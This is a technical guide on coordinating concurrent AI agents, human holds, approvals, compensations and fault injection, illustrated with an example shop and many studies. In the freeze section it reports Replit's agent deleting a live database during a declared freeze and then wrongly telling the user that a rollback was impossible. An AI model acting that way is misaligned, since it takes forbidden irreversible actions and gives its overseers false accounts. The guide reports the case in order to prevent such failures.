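Software can also search an agent system's logs for conflicts after the fact. For *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan wrote detectors for four kinds:

- An agent writes something based on a value that changed while the agent was thinking.
- An agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available.
- An agent builds on another agent's result, which is later withdrawn.
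- The effects of tool calls occur in a different order from the one in which the system committed them.

A computer-checked proof shows that the detectors find every case that fits the formal definitions and flag nothing else. The proof assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Real models don't, so when the detectors flag nothing, that is weaker evidence that no conflict has influenced an agent.

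In test sessions with GPT-4o, the first kind of conflict occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those results, so the figures don't show how common such conflicts are. The shop would learn more by logging each record's version when an agent reads it and again when the agent acts on it. The share of cases where the versions differ would show how often agents act on outdated information, and the number of changes per minute would give the rate for the restart formula.

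Khan also found that locks multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking what the agent had read and retrying after a conflict added about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. The restarts in the CoAgent test added far more overhead, probably because each one repeated a whole task instead of a single round of reading, thinking and writing. Frequent checks on short pieces of work therefore look much more promising than one check at the end of a long run.

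### Evidence from teams of coding agents

The largest teams of agents so far have worked on software. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic wrote a C compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a file to a shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000, and the compiler can compile the Linux kernel.

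This worked well while each agent could take a different failing test. But compiling Linux was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. More locks wouldn't have helped much, because there was only one task to claim. Carlini instead divided the work with a new test, which compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. The agents then found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

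Cursor also got better results by changing how it divided the work. Replacing locks with version checks made the system more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes the final system, in which planners divide up the project and each worker completes one task on its own copy. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

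Cursor had first used one agent to check and merge the other agents' work, but it became a bottleneck. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the work, because many agents tried to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. Leaving errors until then is reasonable for code that nobody is using yet, but in the shop a wrong charge affects a customer immediately.

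Both companies were reporting on their own systems, and neither compared its system with a single agent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks. Letting the main agent hand work to parallel helpers changed the share of completed tasks by −11.9 to +2.3 percentage points, depending on the product, and used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. The helpers were most useful on long tasks and often did harm on short ones.

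In one run, Kimi Code gave 20 helpers different parts of a program and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes. Time ran out before it could combine and test the parts, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests. Kimi Code could have avoided this by using finished parts as they came in and reserving time to combine them.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that parallel helpers in Codex raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence telling a single agent to examine the program it had to rebuild gave most of the benefit much more cheaply. The helpers added less with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked its own work more. It is therefore worth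 testing whether one agent with better instructions would be enough before building a way to coordinate several agents on one task.

### Coordinating the shop's agents

The shop has an easier problem than a coding team because most of its orders are independent. It can run many agents in parallel and still let only one at a time work on each order. Before an agent starts, the harness claims the order with a database write that succeeds only if nobody else has claimed it. If a customer asks to change the address while the order is claimed, the service agent waits for the claim to end or passes the request to the closing agent.

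The claim should expire, for example after two minutes, so that a crash doesn't block the order forever. The first agent might still be running when another takes over, so each claim needs its own number, and the database should reject any write to the order that carries an old one. This protects only the order record. The payment service doesn't check claim numbers, so the second agent still has to reuse the first one's idempotency key for the charge.

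Stock needs a different method, since many orders can draw on the same item. The harness can have the database reduce the stock by one only if at least one item is left. The database checks and updates the stock in a single step, so two agents can't both sell the last item, and neither has to hold a lock while it reasons. An agent shouldn't read the stock level, subtract one and save the result itself, because another sale may happen between the read and the save.

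Booking the shipment is harder, because the address is in the shop's database and the carrier can't check its version. Just before booking, the harness could set the order's status to "booking", provided the address is still the one the agent read. The database would then refuse address changes until the booking's outcome is known. This works only if the database enforces the rule for every program that can edit the order, including the warehouse software.

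## Working alongside human operators

Suppose the agent has charged the card for order 1042 and is about to book the shipment. The customer phones to say that a stranger placed the order with her card, so a support worker puts it on hold. The agent can find out only that the order's status has changed from "paid" to "on hold".

Even in a serializable run, the agent could book the shipment just before the worker places the hold, and the parcel would go to the thief. Her reason for the hold isn't in the record. She may have placed it through a program that the agent's harness doesn't monitor, so the agent isn't notified. She may also have the authority to change the task itself, in which case closing the order is no longer the right aim.

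Not everyone who can edit a record is authorised to place a hold. Warehouse staff may be allowed to correct a stock count but not to cancel an order, and customers can often type into a notes field. The harness should therefore read holds from a field that only authorised staff can set, and shouldn't treat free text as an instruction.

### Responding to someone else's change

The agent and its harness can handle a person's change in four steps:

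1. Just before each write, read the record again and compare its version with the last one read. If it differs, find out what changed and, if the log shows it, who changed it.
2. Leave the change in place, even if it looks like a mistake.
3. Check whether any finished or remaining step depends on the old value.
4. If none does, continue. If the change has a clear consequence, replan. If the agent would have to guess what the person wants, stop and ask.

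In the shop, this could lead to the following responses:

| Change by a person | Response |
|---|---|
| A clerk adds a note about an earlier order | Continue |
| A clerk corrects the address before the booking | Replan: book with the new address |
| A warehouse worker books the parcel by hand | Replan: skip the booking and send the email |
| A clerk lowers the total from €80 to €60 after the charge | Ask whether to refund €20 |
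| A support worker puts the order on hold | Stop, and tell her that the customer has paid |

The agent should check for a hold in the same database step that sets the status to "booking". If the worker tries to set the hold a second later, the request to the carrier may already be on its way, so her screen should show that a booking is in progress. Otherwise she might promise the customer that no parcel will go out.

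### How well agents adapt

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose instructions changed during a task. Agents built on six models worked on 165 web tasks and received a new message about 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, the agents met the final request in 22% to 55% of tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing best. The comparison runs didn't include the message, so the failures could come from poor handling of the change or from the tasks being too hard.

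An agent can accept a change without acting on it. In one failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave a new starting point. It could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the map's form, so its answer described the wrong trip. In the shop, an agent might similarly write that it will use the new address and then submit a booking form that still contains the old one.

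People also change the work itself. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the recorded coding sessions they analysed. They then gave nine models 200 bug-fixing tasks. When an agent reached the relevant code, the software inserted a small edit, usually with a message presenting it as the user's. The edits looked plausible but conflicted with the task. These are the shares of tasks solved by five of the models:

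| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The nine models lost an average of 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest lost little on this benchmark, but on 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%.

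The interruption itself did little harm. Seven of the models also received harmless edits, which lowered their average by only 0.1 points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2. In 63.3% of the cases where a conflicting edit turned a success into a failure, the agent had left the faulty code in place. Announcing the edit didn't reliably help, since three of the four models tested both ways did slightly worse with a message than without one.

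This test rewards an agent for replacing the user's code but not for asking about it. A high score therefore shows that an agent can recognise and repair a conflict, but not that it respects a person's decision. An agent that treated every conflicting change as a bug might take order 1042 off hold and ship it.

An agent may also be unable to tell whether a change concerns it. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), people edited and copied parts of a shared design while an agent was working on it. Some such edits are meant for the agent to build on, while others are the person's own separate work. The study leaves open how an agent could tell them apart.

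### Protecting people's changes

Some coding tools block edits to a file that has changed since the agent read it. *Orchestral AI* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, detects such changes by storing a short fingerprint of each file's contents. Its error message gives the times of the last read and the change, with an instruction to read the file again.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to refuse to edit a file that had changed since the agent last read it. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, newer versions allow the edit if the text to be replaced still appears in the file exactly and unambiguously, and if the agent may read the file without asking. The tool then reports that the file contains other changes. This saves rereading and leaves the person's changes elsewhere in the file intact, but the edit may no longer make sense. For example, a person might change the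 heading of a price list from "including tax" to "excluding tax". An agent that then updates a price further down would still find the old number and replace it with one that includes tax.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* contains a prompt with rules for handling changes the agent didn't make. Codex must never revert them unless the user asks. It should ignore changes in unrelated files and work with changes in files it recently edited. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it must stop immediately and ask. The prompt doesn't make clear whether a new change in an unrelated file also calls for a stop, so a developer who adapts it should decide.

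Kubernetes can track who is responsible for each field of an object, as Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains. If an agent uses this method to change a value that a person manages, the server rejects the request. The agent then has three options:

- leave the field out of its request and give up any claim to it
- adopt the person's value and share responsibility for the field
- force its own value and take over the field

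An agent should need permission to force its changes through when they conflict with someone else's. Kubernetes recommends that controllers, the programs that keep a system in a chosen state, always force their values on objects they own. A developer who copies that setting for an agent removes the protection that conflict checks provide. Ordinary updates also bypass this protection because they never fail over an ownership conflict.

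Field ownership doesn't help if the person changes a different field from the one the agent updates. If the shop stored the hold separately from the order status, the agent could set the status to "shipped" without any conflict, even though the order was still on hold.

A person can also change a system without using the tools that normally manage it. Terraform, HashiCorp's software for setting up servers from a written configuration, finds such changes through drift detection. HashiCorp's *Health* describes periodic checks of whether the infrastructure still matches the configuration. Suppose an engineer gives a server more memory by hand during an emergency. The next check would report the difference, and reapplying the old configuration would undo the fix. An agent that finds such drift should ask whether to update the server or the configuration.

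The shop could compare its orders with the carrier's bookings every hour in the same way. This would reveal a parcel that someone had cancelled on the carrier's website. But an hourly comparison can find a change up to an hour late, so the agent still needs to check for changes just before each write.

### Enforcing a freeze

Operators sometimes declare a freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze he had declared. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this should never have been possible.

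Many reports repeated the agent's own explanations, but at least one of its statements was wrong. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he then did.

Lemkin had told the agent to observe the freeze, but the agent's access still allowed the deletion. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode for planning without making changes. The shop should likewise enforce a freeze by withdrawing the agent's write access. The harness also has to stop queued jobs and automatic retries, because they could change data without any further decision by the model.

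### When to ask

A question is worth asking if:

chance of guessing wrong × harm of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a question takes €2 of a worker's time and shipping a held order costs the shop €40. The agent should then ask if its chance of guessing wrong is above 5%. If a wrong guess about the wording of an email costs only €1, the agent should never ask about it. It also shouldn't ask about anything it can look up, such as whether the carrier has already collected the parcel.

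Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the cost of questions in simulated customer service with eight models. Each question cost one unit of attention, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being unnecessary. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation and scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks. The researchers then capped the number of questions:

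| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost on the tasks | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

A cap of two or three questions saves a lot of effort with a modest loss in performance. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%. The best limit also depends on the model. On telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. The simulated users gave details only when asked, so questions probably look more valuable here than they would with more forthcoming customers.

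The cap didn't apply to confirmations that the service's rules required. The shop should make the same exception. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its questions could ship a held order because it isn't allowed to ask about it.

Answering questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied with the assistant, but they spent less time reviewing its response and were more likely to accept one that contained an error. A worker who has answered a question about an order may therefore need a clear summary of what the agent is about to do.

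The harness also needs a rule for unanswered questions. In Claude Code, questions stay open by default, but a user can set a time limit of up to ten minutes, after which the agent continues on its own judgement. The time limit never applies to requests for permission. In the shop, it might be fine for the agent to continue without an answer about gift wrapping, but it shouldn't treat silence as permission to ship a held order.

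### Approvals that go out of date

A person's approval can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose a manager approves a full refund of an €80 order at 14:00, but the agent is busy until 14:20. At 14:10, a clerk refunds €30 by hand. If the harness checks only that the manager approved the refund, the agent will still refund €80, and the customer will get €110 back.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this fault with live models. One session read a file and requested approval to change it. While the request was waiting, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first approval came through, the software rechecked the user, the file path, the type of operation and the permissions, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer content. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the fault happens.

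Waiting for a person makes such faults more likely. If others change an open order once every ten hours on average, about 10% of approvals will be out of date after one hour and 55% after eight. The harness should therefore attach each approval to the exact action and the version of the record that the manager saw:

| Part of the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund €80 to the card used for order 1042 |
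| Version of the order | 7 |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| Number of uses | One |

Just before sending the refund, the harness checks that the action is unchanged, the order is still at version 7, and the approval hasn't expired or been used. If these checks pass, it marks the approval as used and the order as "refunding" in the same database step. The database then blocks other refunds until the outcome is known. In the example, the clerk's refund would have moved the order to version 8, so the harness would reject the old approval and show the manager the new facts.

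*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar system. Its approvals also list what must stay the same, and any change to the target, the value or the relevant state invalidates them. This could reduce needless requests in the shop if the approval covered the total, earlier refunds and any hold, but not the notes.

The expiry time is still useful because a version number only detects changes to the record, and the manager may have relied on something outside it, such as a phone call or that day's refund budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a purchase that waits for approval while another uses up the remaining budget. The system checks the budget again when the approval arrives and refuses the first purchase. An expiry time alone wouldn't prevent the overspend if the approval came quickly.

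A single-use approval also needs a rule for timeouts. In *HGC* (2026), a proposed control system for companies' agents, each authorisation permits at most one request, so a retry needs a new authorisation. The shop could instead let one approval cover repeated requests with the same idempotency key, because the payment service would still issue only one refund. The usual check before each retry should then cover holds too, since the manager's approval doesn't override a hold someone adds later.

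## Containing and undoing partial changes

Suppose the agent has charged €80 for order 1042 and booked the shipment, but the order database then permanently rejects the update. The shop's record still shows an unpaid order, even though the customer has paid and a parcel is waiting for collection. Retrying won't help, so someone has to complete the order another way or undo the charge and the booking.

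If the cause is technical, such as a renamed field, completing the order is usually better, because the customer still wants the goods. A clerk can enter the status by hand. If the database rejected the update because the customer had just cancelled, the agent should cancel the shipment and refund the charge. Cancelling is still fairly easy at this point because the customer hasn't received a shipping confirmation email.

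### Which actions can be undone

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions by whether software can delay them and whether a later action can reverse them. For the shop, this gives four classes:

| Class | Example | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Can be held back | An email that hasn't gone out yet | Keep it in a queue, then send or discard it |
| Exactly reversible | The order status | Restore the old value, if nobody has changed it since |
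| Reversible at a cost | The charge and the booking | Refund or cancel, which may leave fees and entries on a statement |
| Irreversible | An email the customer has received | Send a correction |

An action's class can change over time, for example when the carrier collects a parcel that the shop could still have cancelled.

Some services offer a provisional version of an action. For example, many payment services can reserve €80 on a card and collect it later. If the rest of the order fails, the shop releases the reservation and no money has moved. The developer should use the provisional version where one exists and record in the inventory when the reservation expires.

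### Doing irreversible steps last

The order of the steps determines how much the agent has to undo after a failure. Take two steps, A and B, that don't depend on each other. Let p be the probability that a step fails and c the cost of undoing it. If A goes first, the agent has to undo it whenever A succeeds and B fails:

expected cost with A first = c_A × (1 − p_A) × p_B

Swapping the letters gives the cost with B first. Comparing the two shows that A should go first if:

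c_A × (1 − p_A) / p_A < c_B × (1 − p_B) / p_B

Steps that often fail and are cheap to undo therefore belong early. For an irreversible step, c is very large, so it belongs last.

Suppose charges fail 3% of the time and cost €1 to refund, while bookings fail 1% of the time and cost €4 to cancel. Charging first costs about €10 in refunds per 1,000 orders, and booking first costs about €119 in cancellations. The email comes last in either case because it contains the tracking number. The harness could also set the order's status to "closing" before charging the customer. The status change costs almost nothing to undo, and it would probably have revealed the database problem before the charge.

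An agent should also delay an irreversible step until it has confirmed every result the step depends on. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has a €1,500 travel budget and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total exceeds the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. It could have avoided this by looking up both prices before booking anything.

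The rule can't remove every risk. If a task has two irreversible steps, the second can fail after the first has taken effect, unless both services let the agent prepare the steps and then confirm them together. In a negotiation, the agent has to send an offer before it learns whether the other side accepts.

### Compensation

A compensation is a second action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. A long database transaction can slow down other work or force it to roll back too. A saga splits the long transaction into short transactions, each with its own compensation. If one fails, the software runs the compensations for those that have already finished.

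The compensations normally run in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the shop, the agent should cancel the shipment before refunding the charge. If it refunded first and the cancellation then failed, the customer would have both the money and the goods.

The harness has to save the information needed for an undo at the time of the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, points out that a system that doesn't do this can't roll back its actions later. Some of the information has to be in permanent storage before the call:

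| Action | Saved before the call | Saved from the reply | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the card | Order number, amount, idempotency key | Payment ID | Refund that payment |
| Update the record | Old status and version | New version | Restore the old status if the version still matches |
| Book a shipment | Order number, address | Booking number | Cancel that booking |

If the harness crashes before it saves the booking number, the restarted harness can still search the carrier's list for the order number. Without a log entry made before the booking, it would have no record that it needed to search.

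RAC, the software built by Perera and colleagues, automates this process. It logs each tool call as pending before running it and adds the result afterwards. When a call fails, RAC retries if the error looks transient, then tries an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes all completed calls in reverse order and reports its actions to the agent.

To do this, RAC must identify which tool reverses which, and where to find the inputs. Cancelling a flight, for example, requires the confirmation number from the original booking. RAC checks the developer's settings first, then the tool's MCP definition, to which the researchers added a field for the undo tool. As a last resort, it uses a language model.

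If RAC finds no undo tool, it treats the call as having no side effects. This avoids false alarms for harmless calls, such as printing a line of text, but it's wrong for a call that sends an email. The shop's inventory should therefore distinguish between "nothing to undo" and "cannot be undone".

### Where undoing goes wrong

Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight ways in which outside systems can end up inconsistent with what a workflow decided. These are the eight, with examples from the shop:

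| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent resends a charge that had already gone through |
| Missing effect | The agent closes the order, but the charge never went through |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund without knowing whether the charge happened |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons the order, but the shipment stays booked |
| Premature effect | The email goes out before the carrier has confirmed the booking |
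| Contaminated result | The email names a delivery slot from a booking that another agent then cancels |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents save different addresses, and no rule decides which comes first |
| Phantom compensation | The agent cancels the order, but the customer has already taken a day off to receive it |

The first three come from an unknown outcome, the next three from the structure of the workflow, and the last two from contact with other agents or people. Four of them matter most for undoing partial changes.

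The agent can avoid an orphaned compensation (a refund for a charge that never went through) by first determining the charge's final outcome, or by using a refund tool that pays only if the charge went through. Even with such a tool, the original charge must be prevented from going through later.

Some changes remain when an undo fails or doesn't exist. An undo is itself a write, so it can time out and needs its own idempotency key. RAC's published procedure stops at the first undo that fails and reports the error, which leaves all the earlier steps in place. Stopping makes sense for the shop's shipment and charge, because a clerk should decide whether to give a refund if the parcel has already left. If the remaining steps don't depend on the failed one, the harness should continue undoing them.

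The other two anomalies arise when someone has already used the result. If the contaminated result is an email the shop sent, the agent can find it in the log and send a correction, but no compensation can give the customer back a day off already taken. The only protection is to hide an action from outsiders until it is final. None of the six systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared covers all eight anomalies, and none controls how outsiders react.

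### How Atomix delays the final decision

In most agent software, an action becomes final as soon as the tool returns. Atomix groups several calls into a transaction and decides later whether their effects should stand. In the researchers' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email:

1. **Record.** Atomix notes what each call reads and changes, including the version of everything the agent has read. The three bookings are reversible, so they run immediately. Atomix holds back the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
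2. **Seal.** Once every call has returned, the orchestrator (the software that runs the agents) declares the transaction complete. If a tool tries to add another read or effect after this, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Wait.** Every transaction has a place in a fixed order. For each resource, such as a particular booking, Atomix tracks how far the earlier transactions have got. The new one waits until all earlier work on its resources has finished, but it doesn't wait for work on unrelated bookings.
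4. **Commit or abort.** If anything the agent read has changed, Atomix aborts the transaction and tries again. The developer can also add a check of the whole transaction, such as whether it stays within budget. On a commit, Atomix sends the email and accepts the bookings as final. On an abort, it discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

A held action can't return a real result. In the shop, the agent needs the carrier's tracking number for the email, so the booking has to run immediately. The carrier then sees the booking before the transaction is final and might act on it.

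### What the Atomix tests found

The main test used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The researchers made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a success only if it left no duplicates or unfinished undo work. They also ran a version in which about 12% of calls failed, in bursts of three. These are the success rates for four of the eight methods, with 30 tasks in each cell except in the column without faults, which had 10:

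| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail | Faults in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% | 67% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% | 43% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% | 60% |

Checkpoint replay restores the saved state of the workflow and runs the failed part again. At the 30% fault rate, it completed 16 tasks and Atomix completed 17, a statistical tie. The other six methods completed 0% to 7% of tasks. The top two were also statistically tied in a larger comparison at the 10% fault rate, with 114 runs for each method (58.8% against 53.5%).

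When failures came in bursts, as they do in real outages, an agent with no protection did almost as well as Atomix, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. The researchers also built all the alternatives themselves, so established products might perform differently.

Atomix's advantage over checkpoint replay was much clearer for irreversible actions. In 500 trials, the agent requested an email that should not go out because, for instance, a later step failed. Atomix sent none of these emails, checkpoint replay sent 200, saga compensation sent 400, and the unprotected agent sent all 500. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything.

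Two older methods also sent no invalid emails once the researchers had written special code for the email tool. One method needed about 50 lines of code per tool and the other about 30, compared with 17 for Atomix. The difference hardly matters for a system with four tools.

### What Atomix needs from the developer

Atomix learns about each tool from an adapter, a small piece of code that the developer writes. The adapter has to state which resources a call touches, which class its effect belongs to and which idempotency key to use. It may also need code for undoing the action or releasing it. Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens when this information is wrong, with 200 trials for each error:

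| Error in the adapter | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists too many resources | No harm, but more waiting |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicts between agents |
| Gives the wrong class | 17 irreversible actions released by mistake |
| Has no undo | 35 actions left in place, with an alert |

When unsure, the developer should therefore list too many resources rather than too few, and treat the action as irreversible. Every call also has to go through an adapter, because Atomix can't delay or undo an action that bypasses the adapters.

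The current version runs in a single process. If a transaction contains two held emails and the second fails permanently, Atomix can't take back the first. It records which one went out and leaves the rest to an operator.

### Four other ways to contain or undo changes

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also delays effects until the end of a task. The system writes file changes to a separate working copy and holds outside actions in an outbox. It then checks the whole task, including which information led to which action, before making anything final.

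Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let an agent return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. Their software restores both the agent's context and its files, and adds a note about what went wrong. SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies sagas by having a language model write a plan with an undo for each step. These two systems, Cordon and RAC differ in what they can reach:

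| System | Can undo | Can't undo | One test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | File changes, and outside actions still in the outbox | Released outside actions, which it only logs for follow-up | Work could resume after all 15 scripted failures |
| RAC | Calls for which it knows an undo tool | Calls for which it finds none | Cancelled two flights after a third booking failed in 2 of 3 runs |
| SagaLLM | Steps for which the model has found an undo | Steps whose undo the model gets wrong or misses | Succeeded on the same flight task in 1 of 3 runs |
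| AgentRewind | The agent's context and files | Anything outside its workspace | Success on 82 engineering tasks rose from 62.2% to 87.8% |

Cordon's test of undoing used no language model and measured whether a prepared bad step left any traces. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores files Git doesn't track, and work could not resume in any of the 15 trials. A more thorough Git cleanup allowed work to resume in 12 trials but didn't restore file permissions. So an ordinary version history may not fully undo changes, even to local files.

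In the flight task, RAC and SagaLLM had to book tickets for three people, but the third booking always failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent left the first two bookings in place in all three runs, even when its prompt explained how to recover. With GPT-5.4, no method succeeded in any of three runs. These samples are far too small to rank the systems.

Perera and colleagues couldn't run the published SagaLLM code, so they repaired it and tested that version. In one task, a machine broke down permanently. With no limit on its attempts, SagaLLM made ten new plans and used five million tokens before giving up.

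### Changes that stop halfway

A single tool call can also fail partway through a change, for example after creating a database table but before registering it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, compared faults at three points, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four workflows. These are the shares of runs that recovered, counting only cases where the agent could do the task without a fault:

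| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local log of calls | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

All the methods did equally well if nothing had changed yet. When the change was half finished, only checking first helped, and in just one of the four workflows. In that workflow, the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and only had to redirect traffic to it.

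In the other three cases, checking wasn't enough. Git had left a lock file that blocked further work, a storage service didn't show the half-finished upload, and a database catalogue didn't match its tables. The agent needs a way to see the intermediate state and a permitted way to repair it. This is a reason for the shop to prefer tools that make one change per call.

These results provide little evidence about compensation, despite the benchmark's name. Sah and colleagues left out sagas and checkpoints, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service. The local log had no undo actions to run, and the benchmark didn't test faults during an undo.

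### Why restoring the agent doesn't restore outside services

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring one generally leaves payment systems, mailboxes and remote services as they are. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 12:00, the agent charges a card €80 at 12:01, and the harness restores the checkpoint at 12:02. The payment has still gone through, but the charge is no longer in the agent's context, so the agent may well charge the card again.

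The AgentRewind test shows how harmful a mismatch can be, even with local files. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back. The agent was working from an outdated description of its files.

Checkpoints are still useful. Mraz and colleagues note that rerunning an agent can't recreate its lost context, because the model may reason differently the second time. But the harness has to keep its log of outside actions and idempotency keys separate from the checkpoint, so that a restore doesn't erase them. After a restore, the harness should add the current state of the outside systems to the agent's context before the next call. In the example, the agent would then see that the customer has already paid.

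### The closing check

The harness should list the intended effects of a run before the agent's first action, then compare that list with what the outside systems contain when the run ends. If it built the list afterwards from its log of calls, a step the agent forgot would be missing from both the list and the outside systems, so the comparison would not reveal it.

For a normal order, the list has four entries: one charge of €80, the status "paid", one booking to the right address and one email. The harness should look up each entry by order number, because looking up only the payment ID in its log would miss a second charge. It also has to allow for the visibility lag and check again later if a request could still go through.

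If the agent has abandoned the order, the list changes. Suppose the customer cancelled order 1042, but the carrier collected the parcel before the agent could cancel the shipment:

| Item | Intended | Found | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | Cancelled | Collected by the carrier | A clerk arranges its return |
| Charge | Refunded | €80 paid, no refund | The clerk decides when to refund it |
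| Order record | "Cancelled" | "Cancelled" | Nothing |
| Email | None | None in the log of sent mail | Nothing |

Atomix similarly labels each effect of an aborted transaction. An effect is "clean" if the undo succeeded, "leaked" if an irreversible action had already gone out, and "unresolved" if an undo failed or is missing. Another label, "partial commit", means that only some of the held actions went out. In a test where 30% of undo attempts failed, Atomix correctly identified which of 600 transactions were clean. With the labelling switched off, it wrongly reported 36 as clean.

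The harness should send the clerk the completed table along with the agent's summary, and mark any entry it couldn't verify as unknown. The order should stay on the clerk's list until every entry in the last column is settled.

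## Testing resilience by injecting faults

Real faults are too rare to test an agent by waiting for them. If the payment service loses one reply in a thousand, the shop has to close about 300,000 orders to see 300 lost replies. With fault injection, a developer causes the faults on purpose in a test copy of the shop and records what the agent does:

1. Choose tasks whose correct end state a program can check.
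2. Put an injector, a small program that can change requests and replies, between the agent and its tools.
3. Fix the kind of fault, the call it affects, how long it lasts and the random seed.
4. Run each task several times with the fault and several times without it.
5. Score the runs from the records of the outside systems.

### Choosing tasks and checking the checker

A test order might start as unpaid, with a total of €80. The correct end state consists of the four effects that the closing check uses. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) checks travel tasks the same way, for instance by looking up whether the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name.

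The developer should also decide in advance what counts as correct when the fault makes the task impossible. If the carrier permanently refuses bookings, the agent should hand the order to a clerk without sending an email. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) counts such restraint as a success when the task's rules require it.

The checker may be wrong. In a manual audit of 20 test environments, *ProbeAgent* (2026) found one with a wrong expected value and five others with an ambiguous output format. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises ruling out errors in the evaluator and the test environment before blaming the agent. The shop could close one test order by hand and confirm that the checker passes it, then add a second charge and confirm that the checker fails it.

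The agent must also be able to do the task when nothing goes wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects a fault only if the model has first solved the clean version. This leaves weaker models with fewer and probably easier tasks, so comparisons between models should use only tasks that all of them solved without faults.

### Where to put the injector

An injector can work at three levels:

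| Level | What it changes | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The code that runs the tool | Lost replies, half-finished writes, false success messages | Faults in the software that carries the messages |
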